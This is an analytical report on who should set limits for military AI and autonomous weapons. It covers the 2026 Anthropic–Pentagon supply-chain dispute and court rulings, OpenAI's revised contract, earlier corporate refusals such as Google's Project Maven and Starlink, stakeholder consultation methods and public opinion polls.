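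On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

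Two days before the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation and called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment that "we are very close here", which Lin found hard to reconcile with the memorandum.

### OpenAI's contract and the staff protests

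OpenAI published its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. It accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, which permitted use "for all lawful purposes", but relied on other safeguards. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, under safety software it operates, and not on devices in the field, where an autonomous weapon might use them. It was confident that these safeguards, along with the involvement of its own staff, would prevent its models from powering autonomous weapons. It also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

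This safeguard is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI can monitor its cloud, whereas Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A drone with no antenna, like the one that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, could not use a model in the cloud. Keeping the model in the cloud gives less protection against a system in which a model in a data centre selects targets and sends them to drones by radio. OpenAI also counted existing policy among its safeguards, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons.

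Most of the public criticism concerned surveillance. In the 2 March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI announced new language that ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the change. The new clause prohibits only "intentional" surveillance of Americans, which leaves room for argument about data that an agency collects by accident. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting messages had raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

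OpenAI's own staff were among the critics. Noam Brown, a researcher there, thought the original wording had left legitimate questions open. According to TechRadar, Brown welcomed the revision but said people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal. Townhall reports that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Some of them later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

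The protests probably helped to change the contract, since the revision came within days, but OpenAI was also losing customers that week, so the two causes are hard to separate. Employees can put pressure on a company because skilled researchers are difficult to replace. But they have no public mandate either, and a company with more compliant staff would not face this pressure.

### Two courts, two answers

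Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The newer one, from 2018, covers the risk that any person will manipulate a product so that it stops working. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the 2018 law. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

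On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Several agencies had also continued to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

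The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic cannot change an installed model, the Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic decides through training how each one behaves. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

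Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the 2018 designation in force, and Lin's ruling against the other measures also stands. In September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026,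 *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had not announced a decision on the request.

The two courts disagreed about how harshly the government may treat a supplier that refuses. Neither decided whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons or who should write the rules for them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, which Amodei had conceded in February.

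### What each side claimed the right to decide

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should determine what the armed forces do. On this view, Congress and the courts have already set the limits, and a supplier that forbids something lawful replaces their policy with its own. The Pentagon also had a practical worry that a restricted model might shut down during an operation and cause it to fail, a concern the D.C. Circuit took seriously. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. A defence ministry could not responsibly depend on such a call while missiles were in the air.

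Anthropic claimed less authority than Hegseth suggested. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and pointed out that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wanted to decide only what his company would sell, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A company that announces its limits in advance is not giving the army orders, provided that the army can buy elsewhere. But Anthropic was the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon needed months to replace it. When a product is that hard to replace, a contract term can work like a veto. This is a good reason for an army to avoid depending on one supplier, but a much weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk, because a company is hardly free to refuse if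 it faces ruin for doing so.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also lets the ministry choose whatever the law of war does not specify, including the confidence threshold.

Some critics thought Anthropic had asked for too little. Its surveillance limit protects only Americans, and Amodei explicitly supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Its weapons limit still allows Claude to be used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, so Claude may influence who dies without controlling a weapon. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had argued that the military should not build intelligence and targeting systems on commercial models, partly because those models contain personal data. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called civilians in conflict zones and ordinary people "the biggest losers in all of this", because secrecy and technical complexity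 will make the effects of military AI hard to study.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would also no longer apply if the weapons became reliable and the oversight became adequate. That puts him closer to Ronald Arkin than to Christof Heyns, who would not accept such weapons at any level of accuracy. No one in the negotiation represented people who share Heyns's view.

Others wanted neither party to decide. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, argued in February that Congress should set the rules for military AI. A statute would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, whereas a contract binds two parties until it expires. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is an argument for changing the law. Congress has been slow to act, although members have since introduced bills. An American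 statute would still give foreign civilians no say.

### Companies that defer, companies that change their minds

Some defence companies reject the role Anthropic claimed. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone and weapons maker Anduril, argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should set military policy. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, wrote in the company's 2020 filing for investors that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more about software but "do not know more about how society should be organized".

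This is a principled position, and it also suits a company that wants government contracts. In the same filing, Palantir told investors that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party, so its deference is incomplete. Karp and Luckey choose which governments to work with, based on which they regard as legitimate, and let those governments decide on the uses. Their deference also works only as well as the public's control over the ministry, and secrecy weakens that control.

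Google went from refusing military AI work to cooperating. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it gave up competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with these principles. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

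In February 2025 Google deleted the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. They may have been right that the world had changed since 2018, but the people the pledge was meant to protect had no part in the decision and could not appeal against it. By September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) had used records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close military ties at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

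Elon Musk's control of Starlink, his satellite internet service, gave him direct influence over a battle. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and the boats lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast during the attack. After Musk denied this, Isaacson corrected the account. Coverage had not extended to Crimea, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on because he feared a major escalation. Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than sabotaging an attack in progress, but many retellings still repeat the original version.

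Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage over parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory there. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the report inaccurate. Whether or not the report is accurate, Ukraine's elected government depended on private decisions that it could neither predict nor overrule. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the arrangement more formal.

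### How much protection a private rule gives

Militaries soon got what they wanted despite these refusals. Other contractors took over Maven, the Pentagon moved to other AI models, and Ukrainian drone boats attacked Sevastopol in October 2022. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, yet one of its minicomputers was reportedly inside the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia four years later. Resellers can easily pass on small computers against the maker's wishes.

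The refusals did have other effects. Because Anthropic would not sign, the public learned that the Pentagon wanted contracts with no limits beyond the law, and OpenAI had to explain its own contract and then revise it. A refusal can also gain time when the product is hard to replace. These benefits come mostly from publicity, so they are greatest when a company explains what it refuses and why.

The evidence is limited because only refusals that become public can be studied. A company that quietly declines a contract, or ships a drone with a stricter threshold than the ministry asked for, may save lives that nobody counts. The known cases also come mainly from large American companies that had the resources to fight their government, and none involved a company's rule operating inside a weapon as it selected a target. Anthropic's limits were contract terms, so even if Hegseth had accepted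 them, the company would have had no direct way to check whether his department followed them.

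## Choosing who takes part and what each party decides

If neither a ministry nor a manufacturer should set a weapon's moral rules alone, somebody has to choose who joins them and how much power each new party gets. These choices can determine the outcome before the discussion begins. For example, a panel of generals and engineers will probably never ask whether the weapon should exist.

### Finding the people whom a drone affects

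Value-sensitive design is a method for identifying the people a technology affects, finding out what they value and turning those values into technical requirements. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it for computer systems in the early 1990s. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) examines how it might work for autonomous weapons and describes three kinds of work that designers move between. They ask whose values count and what to do when values conflict, they interview and observe people, and they examine how particular technical features would help or harm what those people care about.

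The method separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects without using it and whom designers often ignore. Because these categories depend on interaction with the technology rather than on how much someone has to lose, the person a weapon kills oddly counts as an indirect stakeholder.

In the earlier example of an army that wants a loitering munition to use against enemy tanks, the direct stakeholders include the operators who launch it, the commander who orders the launch, and the engineers who train and update its software. Operators know things that the ministry's requirement is likely to leave out, such as what a tired crew overlooks on a small screen. The indirect stakeholders include enemy soldiers, some of whom may be trying to surrender, and civilians in the target area whose tractors look like tanks from above.

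Medical workers should be listed separately from other civilians. The law protects their vehicles and buildings, but that protection depends on the attacker recognising them. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, although the organisation had given American forces the hospital's coordinates. Medical workers who have lived through such a failure can tell designers what might cause another.

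The legislature already represents taxpayers, who pay for the drone and include nearly everyone. The drone will probably never hurt campaigners or faith bodies, but many of them have thought hard about killing, and some share Christof Heyns's objection based on human dignity. Inviting only people with something to lose would leave them out. The Martens clause, which appeals to public conscience, is a good reason to include them.

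Definitions can also exclude people from the process. Boshuijzen-van Burken warns that designers who define "autonomous system" in a way that leaves out some uses may never consult the people those uses affect. For example, a ministry that sees its drone only as an anti-tank weapon may not think to consult farmers.

Nobody yet knows how well the method works for weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken found few published cases in any field where designers had carried it through to a finished product, and none for autonomous systems. Jacobs and Huldtgren argue that without some prior ethical commitment, the method cannot distinguish a moral value from a mere preference, so following the majority's wishes may severely harm a minority, an obvious danger when most participants work for the army.

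### Speaking for people who cannot attend

The people most at risk usually cannot take part, so somebody has to speak for them. Before a war, the ministry doesn't know who they will be, and during one they may live under enemy control, where helping the other side's weapons designers could get them killed.

Refugees and survivors of earlier drone wars know what it is like to live under the threat of drones, though people who have fled one army may want that army hit as hard as possible. Humanitarian organisations work on both sides of a front line and understand how civilians move, shelter and get treatment. But they depend on the trust of both armies, so they may refuse to endorse any weapon. The civilians' own government can claim to represent them, but it also wants to win the war.

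Another option is to appoint a paid advocate whose only job is to argue the absent people's case, much as a court appoints a guardian for a child. The advocate would need a security clearance, a budget for interviewing survivors and protection from dismissal by the ministry. The advocate, too, might presume to know what is best for the people they represent, so they should publish the evidence behind each objection wherever secrecy allows.

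Whoever takes the role should have authority to object but not to consent. A refugee from one city can report that drones made people afraid to gather at funerals, but cannot agree on behalf of strangers in another city that a certain risk of death is acceptable.

### Being informed, being consulted, refusing and voting

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of public participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. She called informing and consulting people tokenism if officials gave no assurance that they would act on what they heard. Her warning is fair, but the people a weapon affects do not all need the same degree of power over it.

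Informing people takes the least effort and is still useful. If a hospital knows which emblems the drone can recognise, and from what height, it can paint its roof accordingly. Legislators and journalists can object only to rules they have heard of. But informing people does not give them the power to change a rule.

Consultation gives the ministry knowledge it lacks. A surgeon from the region might explain that the local ambulances are pickup trucks with no red cross on them. Consultation also suits people who have a claim to be heard but not to govern, such as enemy civilians. The ministry should have to reply in writing, because otherwise it can collect opinions and ignore them.

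A veto protects people whom a majority would outvote. It is also the only power that fully accommodates an absolute objection, since someone who thinks a machine must never kill a person gains little from a somewhat stricter threshold. But giving abolitionists a general veto would amount to a ban, and giving the manufacturer one would let it block every restriction it disliked. A narrow veto that an independent reviewer could use only when a weapon breaks a published rule would avoid both problems. Without a veto, abolitionists would need a chance to argue against the weapon before the ministry orders it, and a right to publish their dissent if they lose.

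Voting can settle a question when people still disagree after hearing each other. It works best among elected legislators, because the public can replace them. On an appointed panel, the result depends on who chose the members, since ten officers, for example, can outvote one surgeon on every question.

For the anti-tank drone, a sensible arrangement would let the legislature vote on whether to buy it and which classes of target it may attack. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could reject the drone if tests showed it exceeded the published limits. The drone would also need its engineers to certify its error rates, which they could decline to do. Operators, medical workers, campaigners, faith bodies and the advocate for foreign civilians would have a right to a written reply, and the commander would always be free not to launch.

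### The Dutch division of roles

Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does work for the defence ministry, propose a more formal scheme in the military journal *Militaire Spectator*. They observe that so many people and programs already contribute to an attack that hardly anyone understands the whole. They would govern the machine with a goal function, a formula that scores possible outcomes by weighted goals, and give different institutions authority over different parts of the formula.

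| Party | Role in the TNO framework |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the ethical and legal goals, including the law of war, preferably for every kind of operation, and updates them as society and technology change |
| Government and military authorities | Set the strategic goals of a particular mission and its constraints, the rules of engagement |
| Commander | Turns these into weighted mission goals, approves or vetoes the plan that the system proposes, and can abort the mission |
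| Manufacturer | Tests before deployment whether the system follows the ethical goals and a range of mission goals |
| Courts | Decide who must answer for unlawful acts, using evidence from the commander, the manufacturer and the system |
| The public, including campaign groups and allied states | Can inspect the published ethical goals |

The system may never change its own goals. The military can also program some rules of engagement as red lines, or absolute prohibitions.

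The scheme has an advantage over leaving moral questions to a programmer's default settings, because legislators who had to write down how much a foreign farmer's life counts could not pretend that the question was technical. But it offers little protection against a bad legislature. If a frightened parliament, a month into a war, gave enemy civilians almost no weight, the commander would have to comply and the manufacturer would verify that the drone complied. The courts would enforce the parliament's choice, because Elands and colleagues ask judges to make sure that everyone honours the ethical goals.

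The law of war limits the goals a parliament can set, since the goals must include that law, but its wording is loose enough that a parliament could set quite harmful goals before it clearly broke the law. Domestic courts might not help much. In the Netherlands, Article 120 of the constitution bars judges from reviewing statutes against the constitution, although they can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with certain treaty provisions. The best guard against a bad Dutch legislature would therefore be a treaty with more precise rules than the present ones.

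Foreigners, including campaign groups, could read the published goals and protest, but nobody has to hear them before the legislature votes. Elands and colleagues describe the goals as a society's "social contract", and civilians on the enemy's side are not party to that contract. The legislature could meet part of this objection by hearing an advocate for foreign civilians before it votes. Publishing the goals also carries a risk, because an enemy that knew how many bystanders would stop an attack could park its tanks beside that many people.

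Two other provisions are worrying. First, if the legislature has not supplied ethical goals when a mission begins, the commander may write them under time pressure and have the legislature evaluate them later. In a sudden war, this exception could become normal practice. Second, anyone who intervenes against the machine's plan must answer for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military, and may have to justify the decision to judges. This gives an uneasy officer a reason not to intervene when a human check matters most.

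Elands and colleagues acknowledge that research has not yet confirmed the framework's benefits. They planned experiments on how people make difficult choices, which might supply the weights, and wanted military and government experts to help with the rest.

### The Pentagon's advisory board

In July 2018, a month after Google announced it would withdraw from Project Maven, Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Inside Defense reported that the board planned to gather views around the country while employees at several technology companies still opposed working for the military.

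The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members at the meeting that approved the principles. They included the roboticist Daniela Rus, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, Milo Medin of Google and Kurt DelBene of Microsoft. Six days before the meeting, Microsoft had won the Pentagon cloud contract that Google had stopped competing for. Some of the voting members thus came from companies that stood to sell AI to the Pentagon, though this doesn't show that anyone voted for commercial reasons.

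The Defense Innovation Board listened to a wide range of people. Its *AI Principles* describe a 15-month study with two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables. The roundtables included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The board received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested its draft in a classified session against intelligence about possible uses of AI in war. An informal working group that included officials from partner countries met 13 times, according to the board's supporting document. Ordinary members of the public had less opportunity to argue. At one public meeting, each speaker had up to two minutes and board members could not respond (Defense Innovation Board, 2020, minutes).

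On 31 October 2019 the board approved five principles, unanimously according to the US Department of Defense (2019). Under these principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for the results. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people. A traceable system has data and methods that experts can understand and audit. A reliable system has a defined use and passes tests for that use throughout its life. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it misbehaves. None of the five principles restricts what a weapon may attack, sets a confidence threshold or requires a person to approve a strike.

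The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, who credited the board and promised that the principles would guide testing and deployment. The Pentagon also changed "unintended harm" to "unintended consequences" in the principle on governable systems. In 2023 it wrote the principles into its revised Directive 3000.09, which sets its rules on autonomous weapons.

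It is unclear how much force the principles have in 2026. The board could only advise, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's January order on AI contracts suggests that his department does not want suppliers to hold it to limits stricter than the law.

### The forum on a European combat aircraft

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a plan by France, Germany and Spain for a new fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them over a network. In 2019 Airbus, the main German contractor, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up a forum on how to use technology responsibly in the project. Fraunhofer FKIE called it an independent panel that would propose ethical and legal "guard rails". Airbus (2020) said the members were unpaid and answered only to their own consciences.

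The FCAS Forum was unusually open about who attended. Its *Topics & Protocols* give agendas and names for meetings from September 2019 to March 2023. The last list has 29 names, including four people from Airbus; seven from German ministries, the air force and the foreign intelligence service; two theologians; and a novelist. Members of parliament were due to come as guests. Across all the meetings, the lists show nobody from a medical or humanitarian organisation, no French official, and one Spanish officer, who came once. Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System* nonetheless describes "society as a whole" as taking part, through political foundations, universities and think tanks.

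The forum did admit at least one serious critic, the political scientist Frank Sauer, who attended from the first meeting. He belongs to an organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argued that states should accept a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The forum put the article on its website.

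The work produced a white paper by Airbus engineers and demonstration software. The engineers applied a European Union checklist of 131 questions about trustworthy AI to several possible uses of the aircraft, and concluded that designers had to build in meaningful human control at key points. Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and a software company for the software, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. Airbus was therefore paying the other organiser of the ethics panel.

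Jens Hälterlein, a researcher at Paderborn University, studied the forum's published papers for a chapter in the collection by Bächle and Bareis. He called the forum "a purely German affair" and found that hardly any of them questioned whether to develop autonomous weapons. He also examined the demonstration software, which displays an aerial photograph and labels one vehicle as a Russian air-defence system with a probability of 83 per cent. A magnified image marks the cannon and the radar, and green ticks appear beside the rules of engagement and the signals intelligence. The operator can click for more detail before confirming the target.

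Hälterlein argues that this cannot make the operator truly responsible. An operator who checks every label loses the speed that justified the software, while one who does not check has to trust it. Marking the radar does not explain why the software classified it as a radar. The scene also contains only two vehicles. On a busy street, the software would have to leave some out, and whoever set the cut-off would decide which ones the operator noticed. More broadly, he objects that training soldiers to be responsible and designing helpful screens take the place of binding law.

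He worked from published documents, which he accepts may not represent every member, and Sauer's article is a clear exception to the pattern. His criticism of the software is still convincing. It also reveals a weakness in the forum, because a panel with more outsiders might have asked to see the busy street. The published agendas list presentations and discussions, but they don't record the forum making Airbus or the ministry change any requirement.

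In June 2026 France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter because the companies building it could not agree. A German official said the network connecting aircraft and drones would continue, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). The network is the part that most needs guard rails, but the forum's published record of meetings stops in March 2023.

### Australia's method

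Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group tried a single workshop. It reports that 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. They came from the armed forces and other government agencies, civil society, universities and the defence industry.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), published in February 2021, presents the workshop's results. Australian Defence Magazine lists its 20 topics, which include safety, de-escalation, and protected symbols and surrender. The report sorts them under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It also offers project teams a checklist, a table for recording risks, and a plan for showing that a system meets its legal and ethical requirements. These tools are more practical than the American principles because an engineer can fill them in, but the project team still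 has to find the hard answers. For example, a team could record how its drone recognises surrender, and no one would have to cancel the drone if the answer was poor.

Devitt and colleagues noted that their results came from "a single workshop only" and did not represent the government's views, and that more stakeholders were needed. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report to support the "potential development" of policy.

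Some projects did use the method. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe its use on Athena AI, software meant to help soldiers recognise protected people and places, such as hospitals. Two of the six authors had helped write the method and another ran the company behind Athena, so the paper is not an independent test. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* applied the method to a command system that existed only as a concept, and called for further tools and clearer terms. The method is still usable in 2026, but nothing in it has ever required anyone to use it.

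### When consultation becomes cover

The organisers of all three bodies wanted military AI to go ahead, and they chose whom to invite. Some selection is unavoidable, since a useful panel needs people who understand radar and the law of war, but it becomes a problem when the panel's purpose is to win approval. Umbrello (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, recommends value-sensitive design partly because it could "promote social acceptance" of such weapons, and names "primarily military stakeholders" as the people whose values designers should identify. Boshuijzen-van Burken replies that leaving out society weakens the claim that the method would win society's acceptance. A more serious problem is that, if acceptance is the goal, a participant who remains opposed looks like a failure of the process, even though that person may be right.

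Secrecy makes it easier for an organiser to use public discussion of fairness and trust as cover while a few officials set the confidence threshold in private. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests using hypothetical cases, or meeting different groups separately so that classified information does not leak between them. Hypothetical cases can help people work out general rules, but people cannot use them to check whether the real drone follows those rules.

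Mahr concludes in *Rethinking participatory technology assessment in security governance* that public participation in security technology is mostly symbolic, because secrecy and claims of urgency leave outsiders little to influence. Mahr's main case is Project Maven, where the Pentagon held no formal public consultation. This shows how easily a ministry can do without participation, but it is weak evidence about what a properly designed process would achieve. The remedies Mahr discusses include advisory boards with security clearance, closed parliamentary hearings, independent ombudsmen and regular public reports. Advisers with clearance can see the real threshold but may become reluctant to criticise the people who granted their access. An ombudsman whom parliament appoints and the ministry cannot dismiss would have less reason to hold back.

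An outsider without security clearance can learn a good deal about a consultation from its membership list and its dates. The list should include somebody the organiser would rather have left out, and Sauer's inclusion counts in the German forum's favour. The first meeting should come before the ministry fixes the target classes, because after that the members can only comment on them. The forum also did well on timing, since it began about two decades before the aircraft was due to fly.

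A group's written task shows whether its members could have recommended against building the weapon. The Pentagon, for example, asked its board for principles on using AI, so the board was unlikely to recommend a ban. If critics took part, the final report should contain their dissent and the organiser's reasons for rejecting it. A report full of agreement on such a divisive subject suggests that the critics were absent or that somebody removed their objections.

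The best evidence of a body's influence is a changed requirement, shown with its old and new wording. A directive includes the American board's principles, but none of the three bodies has published a target class, a threshold or a rule for lost radio contact that it caused anyone to change. Some changes may be secret, but an independent person who has seen them should be able to confirm publicly that they exist.

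## Finding out what people want the weapon to respect

Members of a panel speak mainly for themselves, so even a well-chosen panel cannot tell a ministry how many other people share each view. Researchers have tried three ways of finding out. Opinion polls ask people whether they approve of autonomous weapons. Participatory value evaluation gives people a fixed budget to spend on a weapon's features, so they must give up some features to get others. In a value deliberation process, a small group ranks options, discusses the values behind the rankings, and ranks again. The results differ so much that a ministry could justify quite different policies by choosing a different method.

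### Opinion polls

The longest series of polls comes from Ipsos, a market research company that asked people in several countries the same question in 2017, 2018 and 2020. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, paid for the last two polls. Ipsos told people that the United Nations was reviewing weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose* (2019) gives average opposition of 56 per cent in 2017 and 61 per cent in 2018.

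The third round reached 20,505 adults in 28 countries. According to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 61 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent had no opinion. Opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 per cent. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, with 56 per cent in favour, but the sample there was more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, as it was in China, Russia and seven other countries. Of the opponents, 66 per cent objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 per cent worried that nobody would be accountable, and 42 per cent feared technical failures.

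In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), a spokeswoman took these results as a reason for "strong preventive measures". Campaigners also cite such polls as evidence of the public conscience referred to in the Martens clause. The polls do show widespread unease, but the question did not specify what the weapon would attack. Respondents could have been judging weapons as different as a robot that hunts people and a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

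More recent polls come mostly from the United States. In September 2025 Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In February 2026, in the week of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) puts the figure at 81 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans. Forty-nine per cent of respondents supported researching AI-controlled weapons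 but not deploying them.

The same poll asked who should set the limits. According to ITIF, 53 per cent thought companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while only 29 per cent said companies must give the military full access. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a March survey of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. These answers suggest that many Americans accept a manufacturer's right to refuse. But people answered during a public quarrel, and some were probably also giving their opinion of Hegseth.

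A badly worded question can make a poll almost useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked 2,200 people in a single question whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Its *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) records 43 per cent answering "Yes, definitely" and 23 per cent "Yes, probably". Someone who feared surveillance but would have accepted the weapons could not say so. On a separate, clearer question, 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, as Rocco reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. Even so, some of them may have wanted a person to approve every shot, while others may have been satisfied with an officer choosing the area and the hour.

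### How wording and context change the answers

A survey experiment can measure the effect of wording. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the version they read. In experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were considerably more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Gallup saw a similar shift in 2025 when it asked people to suppose that another country was building AI weapons, and it describes Americans' support as conditional.

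Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, Prague researchers who study public attitudes to weapons, ran an experiment with Anja Dahlmann to examine the reasons behind Americans' views. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed that an autonomous weapon made more mistakes than one under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity, the basis of Christof Heyns's objection, made people more likely to oppose the weapons. Many opponents therefore seem closer to Ronald Arkin, who would accept a machine that spared more civilians than human soldiers do.

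Most of these experiments are biased. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary of a newer experiment in several countries, points out that earlier ones relied almost entirely on Americans and often described the targets as "terrorists", which may have raised approval.

Wording may also explain why a large recent survey seems to contradict Ipsos. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Respondents in every country rated that system lowest, which agrees with the earlier polls. But its average rating fell below 4,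 the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

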